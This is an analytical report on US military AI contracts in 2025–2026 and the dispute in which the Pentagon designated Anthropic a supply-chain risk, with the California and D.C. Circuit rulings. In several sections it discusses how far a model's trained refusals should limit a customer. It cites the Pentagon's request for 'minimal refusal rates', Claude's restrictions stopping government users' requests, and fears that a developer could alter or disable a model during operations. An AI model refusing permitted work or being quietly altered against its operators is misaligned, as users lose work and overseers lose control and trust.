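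There is no agreed test for whether a model is neutral. The word "intentionally" should protect developers, because an official would have to show what the developer meant to do. But a developer accused of bias would find it just as hard to prove its innocence. Sacks's later accusation that Anthropic made "woke AI" was therefore relevant to whether the company could sell to the government, as well as to its reputation.

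The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it applies mostly to the civilian sales that bring in the least money. Its title shows which kind of bias the administration worried about. Nine days before Trump signed it, the Pentagon had announced an award to xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had just produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

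### The largest agreements

| Supplier | Buyer and date | Ceiling | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Pentagon, 2022 | $9 billion, shared | Several years | Cloud computing |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Pentagon, July 2025 | $200 million each | Two years | Prototypes using frontier models |
| Palantir | Army, July 2025 | $10 billion | Up to 10 years | Data and AI software |
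| Anduril | Army, March 2026 | $20 billion | Up to 10 years | Software, sensors and other equipment |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | Pentagon, May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | AI on classified networks |

Palantir's agreement with the Army replaced 75 separate contracts. The Army expected to save money through bulk discounts and by avoiding resellers' fees, and stressed that $10 billion was a maximum, not a commitment (U.S. Army, 2025). Its chief information officer told reporters that many similar deals would follow, according to Defense One's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025). Eight months later, the Army merged more than 120 purchases of Anduril's products in the same way (U.S. Army, 2026). Mathews (2026) thought this might mark the Pentagon's move from pilot projects to large bets on a few start-ups.

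An Anduril official called the company's Army agreement, worth up to $20 billion, an "ordering guide". The first order was worth $87.7 million, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says New $20 Billion Army Enterprise Deal Is An ‘Ordering Guide’*, or about 0.4% of the maximum. Spending on some contracts never comes close to the maximum. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but the work did not produce an effective prototype and the Army later transferred it to Anduril.

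Actual revenue is a better measure of size. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) calculated that Anduril took in $912 million from defence contracts in fiscal 2025 and Palantir $903 million, while Lockheed Martin, the largest traditional contractor, took in $76 billion. The newer companies are growing much faster. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defence revenue rose by 143% and Palantir's by 54%. If the Army spent the full $10 billion of its Palantir agreement evenly over ten years, Palantir would receive $1 billion a year from it, slightly more than it earned from all its defence work in 2025.

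The Army says Anduril's agreement will not replace competition for future programmes. That promise may be hard to keep, because an officer who can order from a list at agreed prices has little reason to spend months comparing suppliers. This convenience would also make Anduril harder to replace later.

### Which models does the military use?

Most military staff use frontier models through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 to more than three million potential users, with Google's Gemini as its only model. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was never added, because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on limits to its use. Google was therefore the only supplier to the largest group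 of AI users in the government for almost nine months.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced in May that more than 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months and entered "tens of millions" of prompts. That is roughly 3 to 15 prompts per user each month, so many people had tried it but the average user did not rely on it.

The announcement also said that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. But in September an official with access to the portal told DefenseScoop that they could not build agents there or connect it to an email inbox. The official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The difference probably reflects the restrictions on the Pentagon's systems more than the quality of its models, which suggests that approving a model is not enough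 to make it useful.

The Pentagon depended most on Anthropic for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement named seven companies and officials added Oracle later the same day. SpaceX was on the list because it had taken over xAI.

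Of the eight companies, Oracle and Amazon are included mainly for their cloud services, and Nvidia for its chips and open models, rather than as competing suppliers of frontier models. The Pentagon would not say what it was paying any of them. An official told the Miami Herald that some had active contracts, while others had only an agreement and were waiting for a contract.

By 10 September the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, Michael told reporters. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets and plan operations, had switched months earlier. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending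 the decision to drop it, so his comparison is weak evidence about the models. But the speed of the move shows that a frontier lab can lose a military customer within months, even after other companies have built its model into their systems.

### What the contracts show

In September 2026 The Intercept published two articles based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the four July 2025 awards and later amendments, but include only one agreement for classified networks, OpenAI's.

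The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) shows that all four labs agreed to do more than deliver software. They promised to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, brief officials on where the technology was heading, join "tabletop exercises" that simulate real situations, and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for buying AI.

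This exchange may be worth more to a lab than the $200 million. A company that knows what the Pentagon intends to buy can start building it before competitors hear of it, and if it helps write the strategy, it can steer the Pentagon towards products it already sells. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for consulting the labs, because few outsiders understand frontier models well enough to advise on them. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees a conflict of interest in asking companies to assess the dangers of their own products, and told The Intercept that independent assessors should do it.

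OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 goes further by letting the company place its own engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations in the field. It also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one.

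In the most disputed passage, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon, and the Pentagon wanted a model that would refuse as rarely as possible. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in version P00003 of the contract. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that the company accepted an expanded version with that number.

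OpenAI says that the page is an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was labelled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing".

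OpenAI may well be right, since contract versions often keep the same number while lawyers revise them. But nobody can check this without the final text, which the Pentagon could release. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI and the Pentagon do not deny that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

The request has an innocent use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with an ordinary commercial version of Claude because it refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably about dangerous diseases. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and its rules for defence customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. A military also needs a model that will discuss weapons. But "minimal" does not specify which refusals should remain. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing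 autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If a customer could have refusals trained away, those limits would depend more on the wording of the contract and less on the model.

### How much money is at stake?

The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's contract covers two years, which averages $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which it put at $17 billion in a securities filing. The award mattered more when Anthropic received it. The same $25 million would have been about 1.8% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, which was $1.4 billion.

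Anthropic's federal business was growing quickly, however. The company hired its first head of public-sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, in January 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI startup Anthropic to build out public sector team* (2025). Fourteen months later, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (a formal finding that a product endangers government systems), he and two colleagues told a federal court what the company could lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main figures.

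| What Anthropic said it could lose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| Expected recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026 | More than $500 million a year |
| Revenue from defence contractors and others dependent on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% |
| Total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" of dollars |

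These amounts overlap, so they should not be added. The total is several times larger than the public-sector figure, so Anthropic expected most of the damage to come from private customers. Hegseth had announced that defence contractors must not do any business with Anthropic, even on projects unrelated to the military. A bank or manufacturer with some Pentagon work could decide that buying Claude was not worth the risk.

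One Anthropic partner had already switched to a competitor's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic said the switch ended its hopes of more than $100 million in sales. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total ran into trouble, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

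Anthropic had a strong incentive to make these losses look large, because it was asking for an emergency order to stop them. Much of the money was revenue it only hoped to earn. The court granted the order on 26 March, which limited the effects, and the worst losses did not happen. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reported that the company's revenue later passed $30 billion. That growth does not prove the forecast wrong, since the court blocked most of the measures on which the forecast was based. Even so, more than $500 million a year from the public sector would be under 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The litigation was still going on in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

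Political favour matters because a president can direct every agency at once. When Trump told the government to stop using Claude, the GSA suspended it the same day, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week. But favour does not explain every award. The Pentagon awarded xAI its contract, worth up to $200 million, in the summer when Trump had publicly fallen out with Musk and was threatening to cancel his companies' contracts.

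### Who owns the defence suppliers?

Several leading members of the Tech Right own stakes in companies that sell AI to the military. Peter Thiel still chairs Palantir's board. According to Toh and Ayoub, early investors in Anduril included Thiel's firm Founders Fund, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Marc Andreessen. Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, co-founded Anduril. Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, Lux Capital and Lonsdale's firm 8VC have invested in a wider group of start-ups that make drones and military software.

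The size of most of these stakes is private, but changes in the companies' value show how much depends on future contracts. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, twice its value a year earlier. The increase of about $30 billion was more than 30 times what the company received from defence contracts in 2025. Its investors gain when people expect the Pentagon to buy more from start-ups, even well before it does. They therefore have a financial interest in how the Pentagon buys and how seriously Washington takes the threat from China, as well as in individual sales.

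Owners of the older suppliers can also profit from newcomers. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Thiel's company Palantir for important parts of their technology. Palantir gave the military access to Claude, so until 2026 it had a commercial interest in Anthropic's success with the Pentagon. Toh and Ayoub worry that the military may come to depend on a few technology firms instead of a few traditional contractors.

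Some of these investors and their former employees now advise or work for the Pentagon. In summer 2026, Andreessen, Thiel's associate Blake Masters and Theo Wold of Palantir joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, was confirmed as the Army's second-ranking civilian in September 2025, six months before the Army signed its $20 billion agreement with the company. He had promised to give up his remaining stock and to stay out of most decisions affecting Anduril's finances.

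Reflection AI is one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list for classified networks. Its investors include 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Trump Jr. led the firm's investment in Reflection, according to the Bulletin. Neither the value of that stake nor the amount the Pentagon will pay Reflection is public, so outsiders cannot measure the size of the conflict of interest.

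## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and what have the courts decided?

Anthropic barred the American military from using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to accept no such restrictions from any AI supplier. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

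### How the dispute began

The limits were part of Anthropic's usage policy and had applied since the Pentagon first used Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance and its 2025 contract while both limits were in force.

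The disagreement started in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language by email.

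Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he did not think Claude could do the job reliably yet, and a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not address. If he was right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have resolved that concern.

On 9 January Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, any exception for Anthropic would also have been an exception to department policy.

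The Pentagon grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made officials worry that Anthropic might one day disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the mission. The record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the mission.

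### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

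The two threats seem to contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military needs it. The Pentagon could answer that a tool becomes a risk when the military depends on it and someone else controls it, but that doesn't explain why forcing a supposedly untrustworthy company to keep supplying Claude would have made anyone safer.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

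The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, calling his decision final.

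The formal justification came after the announcements. Michael finished a four-page memorandum one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic learned of it by email on 4 March, but said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days. The D.C. Circuit dates that order to 6 March and the California court to 5 March.

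Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic on the morning of 4 March, two days after describing the company as an "unacceptable national security threat". He sent Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know a tool will work on every lawful mission and cannot plan around a supplier's views, even if the supplier has good intentions. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That call might take too long in a fast-moving attack. Voters also have no way to remove Amodei, as they could a government that uses AI badly.

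This argument is also stronger for AI than for most weapons, because an AI developer's values can affect which requests its model carries out, while a missile maker's opinions don't affect where the missile goes. And if the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude directly, the model could still enter Pentagon systems as part of a contractor's product.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over the military's lawful uses of it.

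Anthropic argued that the government had accused it of disloyalty over a disagreement about contract terms, in order to punish it for its public views on AI safety. It also complained that officials had acted before showing it their evidence or hearing its response. It never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to keep Claude out of military systems if the two sides cannot agree on terms, but it does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out in her March ruling (reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) that Hegseth's announcement would have disqualified a defence contractor for running its customer service chatbot on Claude. Trump's order, she wrote, would even have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude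 to design a website.

Support for the two sides cut across the usual political camps. Krumins and Ligon list D.C. Circuit briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations and 149 former judges. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, joined another. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government. The trade associations' members also sell to the government and feared similar treatment.

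### Why there were two cases

Congress passed the older of the two laws after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains left military computer systems open to attack. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across the government. It is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Under both laws, an official must determine in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

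| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or "otherwise" subverting a system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or "otherwise" manipulating a product |
| Reach | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
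| Warning to the supplier | No general duty to warn in advance | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| Court that hears a challenge | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the 2018 act, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March. It could choose the court only for the first, which it brought in California. Michael later accused the company of picking a favourable court there and called the D.C. Circuit "more of a national security-oriented forum", as Vincent reported two weeks before that court ruled.

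### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her while the case continued. In her ruling on the merits on 27 August, she found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the older law.

To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found direct evidence of the motive in Michael's memorandum, where he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also cited Hegseth's post, in which he attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. She was not persuaded that the contract dispute alone would have led to such severe measures, because the Pentagon had accepted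 the same limits for about two years and the private negotiations had been polite.

The government's technical argument also changed during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government produced no contrary evidence. Its lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

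The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Lin thought officials had given no concrete reason to fear sabotage, and their own actions suggested they did not fear it. After the designation, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. News reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

Lin read the older law as aimed at hidden attacks by adversaries, such as malicious code. A company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description. She also found that the Pentagon had ignored its own safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the law required them to.

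The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin replied that contractors had no reason to assume that.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on one broad question, whether Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give such an order. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

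### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more favourable to the government from the start. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

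At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges split the same way on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049. Trump had appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, had appointed Henderson.

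Katsas, writing for the majority, started with how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a written "constitution" of values that include privacy and political freedom. He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also thought the question about the overseas mission had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

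The majority then had to decide whether this made Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the 2018 act. The definition covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from the trade association CCIA, Kappler explains that the majority gave both words broad dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" meant to arrange or control something skilfully, to "deny" meant to decline to allow it, and neither required bad intent. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but wrote that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

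Katsas also answered Anthropic's point that it could not switch Claude off remotely. He wrote that the Pentagon will need new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". This was a better argument than Michael's original warning, because Anthropic does control the training of each new version. But the Pentagon can test a new version before adopting it, or keep the old one while it looks for another supplier. The majority still thought Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely rather than study every contractor's use of Claude.

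The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. Katsas concluded that any mistake about advance notice had done no harm, and that the Constitution allowed the Pentagon to hear the company after acting because the matter was urgent. The finding of no harm is not very convincing, because Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before Anthropic saw any of the evidence, and an official is more likely to consider objections with an open mind before making such an announcement.

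On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It excluded the company only after he refused the contract term.

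### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the whole list describes deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, and the legislative history persuaded her that Congress had such "nefarious actors" in mind. Anthropic, by contrast, had openly enforced limits that the Pentagon knew about.

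She also objected to the consequences of the majority's definition. CCIA quotes her argument that any contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product would present "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" it. Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the free speech question.

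Henderson's reading is more convincing. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition almost any of them could be a supply-chain risk. The secretary would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary, but the definition would no longer stop the secretary from treating suppliers like saboteurs. The wording does give the majority some support, since Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

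In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it wanted to address. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court and represents companies with contracts to protect, also thinks the decision will deter technology companies from working with the military.

### Where the two courts really disagree

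The rulings are compatible on the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, according to Bot Mutiny, and held only that the 2018 act is broader. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted and whether Anthropic received a fair hearing.

The timing of events cannot settle the question of motive. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused to sign and publicly criticized the Pentagon, so the punishment a day later could have been a response to either. Hegseth had made his threat two days before the statement and made it conditional on the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's explanation, as does the ban on contractors, which was far broader than the contract dispute required.

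In California, the government weakened its own case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin concluded that signing the contract would not have saved the company, so its refusal to sign could not fully explain the exclusion. Michael was still trying to get Anthropic to sign on 4 March, which weakens a possible reply from the government that the dispute had destroyed its trust and a reluctant signature would not have restored it.

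Most likely, Anthropic's refusal triggered the exclusion and its public criticism made the response harsher. The two courts would treat such mixed motives differently. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove it would have acted the same way without that speech. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

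The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which are the hardest to justify on security grounds. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. A judge could reasonably find the first two measures vindictive and still doubt that the exclusion was. But the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the exclusion from much of the same evidence.

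### What remains in force

| Measure | Effect | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies stop using Claude | Lin ruled against agencies carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors, 27 February | Military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the older law, 3 March | Excludes Claude from national security systems | Lin set it aside |
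| Designation under the 2018 act, 3 March | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them | In force; the D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon. The military cannot use Claude, nor can its suppliers when they work on military systems. Some suppliers may avoid it altogether, because a company with several products has to make sure that none of its work for the Pentagon depends on Claude.

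On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which the full D.C. Circuit would decide the case again in place of the three-judge panel. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those three cases are only a modest guide, since the full court rehears very few panel decisions. If it refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

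The California ruling may not be final either. The government had appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny reports that *Wired* expected years of appeals in the two cases.

The Pentagon has been removing Claude while the court cases continue. The 180-day deadline passed around the beginning of September, but about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved off Claude by 10 September. Michael expected to finish by the end of that month. The missed deadline suggests that Claude was difficult to replace in some systems, though Michael did not identify them. The military also kept using Claude for classified work for more than six months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic a hearing first.

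Winning a rehearing would not by itself bring Claude back into those systems, because neither court has questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. But it would remove the designation that keeps Claude out of contractors' military work and make it harder for a future secretary to use the 2018 act against a company that insists on limits.

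## Did rivalry for contracts deepen the ideological split?

On 27 February 2026, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The dispute made the two companies much more hostile to each other, but it did not create the wider split over AI safety, which was already visible two years before the Pentagon's first large awards to frontier labs.

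Three explanations could account for how Anthropic's competitors behaved. They predict different evidence, though each could be partly true.

| Explanation | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rivalry: companies use ideological attacks to win business | Attacks begin when contracts are at stake and stop when interests change; competitors welcome Anthropic's exclusion |
| Belief: older convictions decide which contracts a company accepts | Disputes follow divisions older than the contracts; companies with the same convictions accept or refuse the same terms, even at a cost |
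| Control: the government's demands sort companies into camps | Companies with different convictions sign similar terms; the break comes when the government changes its demands |

### The quarrels before the contracts

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published an essay urging readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". Axios' *Silicon Valley's contemporary divides* contrasted his view with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted developers to build guardrails into AI early. Meanwhile, the investor Ron Conway was bringing AI executives and policymakers together to discuss safety. Competition for the Pentagon's July 2025 awards cannot have started this argument, so the timing supports the explanation that the split arose from beliefs. Other commercial motives remain possible. Elon Musk was already talking about starting a competitor to OpenAI with less left-leaning technology, so his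 business plan and his ideological complaint appeared together.

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in an October 2025 post, before the contract dispute became public. He was complaining about state laws, and he had no frontier lab of his own to promote. Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing the GenAI.mil portal that autumn, but there is no public evidence that those talks prompted his post.

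The July 2025 awards are harder to explain by belief. Anthropic's fears about AI were well known, yet the Pentagon gave it the same $200 million ceiling as xAI, whose founder mocked such caution as "woke". In January 2026 Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use" terms, and the break with Anthropic followed within two months. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that an official acknowledged the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. This sequence favours the control explanation.

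Some companies had also loosened their principles before the Pentagon demanded it. The Intercept notes that OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year later. Both companies may have sincerely changed their minds. But if a company loosens its principles as a market opens, those principles don't reliably predict which contracts it will accept.

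### OpenAI's agreement

On the evening of 26 February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's opposition to using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that he called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry" but said he still wanted an agreement for classified work. The next morning he said the Pentagon should not threaten AI companies with the Defense Production Act, as OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported. He announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that night.

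OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said it had protected its principles in other ways. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field such as weapons. OpenAI would use its own software to screen the Pentagon's requests, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. The contract also cites existing laws on surveillance and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons.

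This left two gaps. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse it in bulk could amount to mass surveillance. The limit on weapons rested partly on the Pentagon's own policies. The lawyer Charlie Bullock pointed out that the Pentagon can change those whenever it wants, in a post quoted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

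OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two sides agreed to it. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the clause that bars the models from independently directing such weapons has no date and applies only where law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control".

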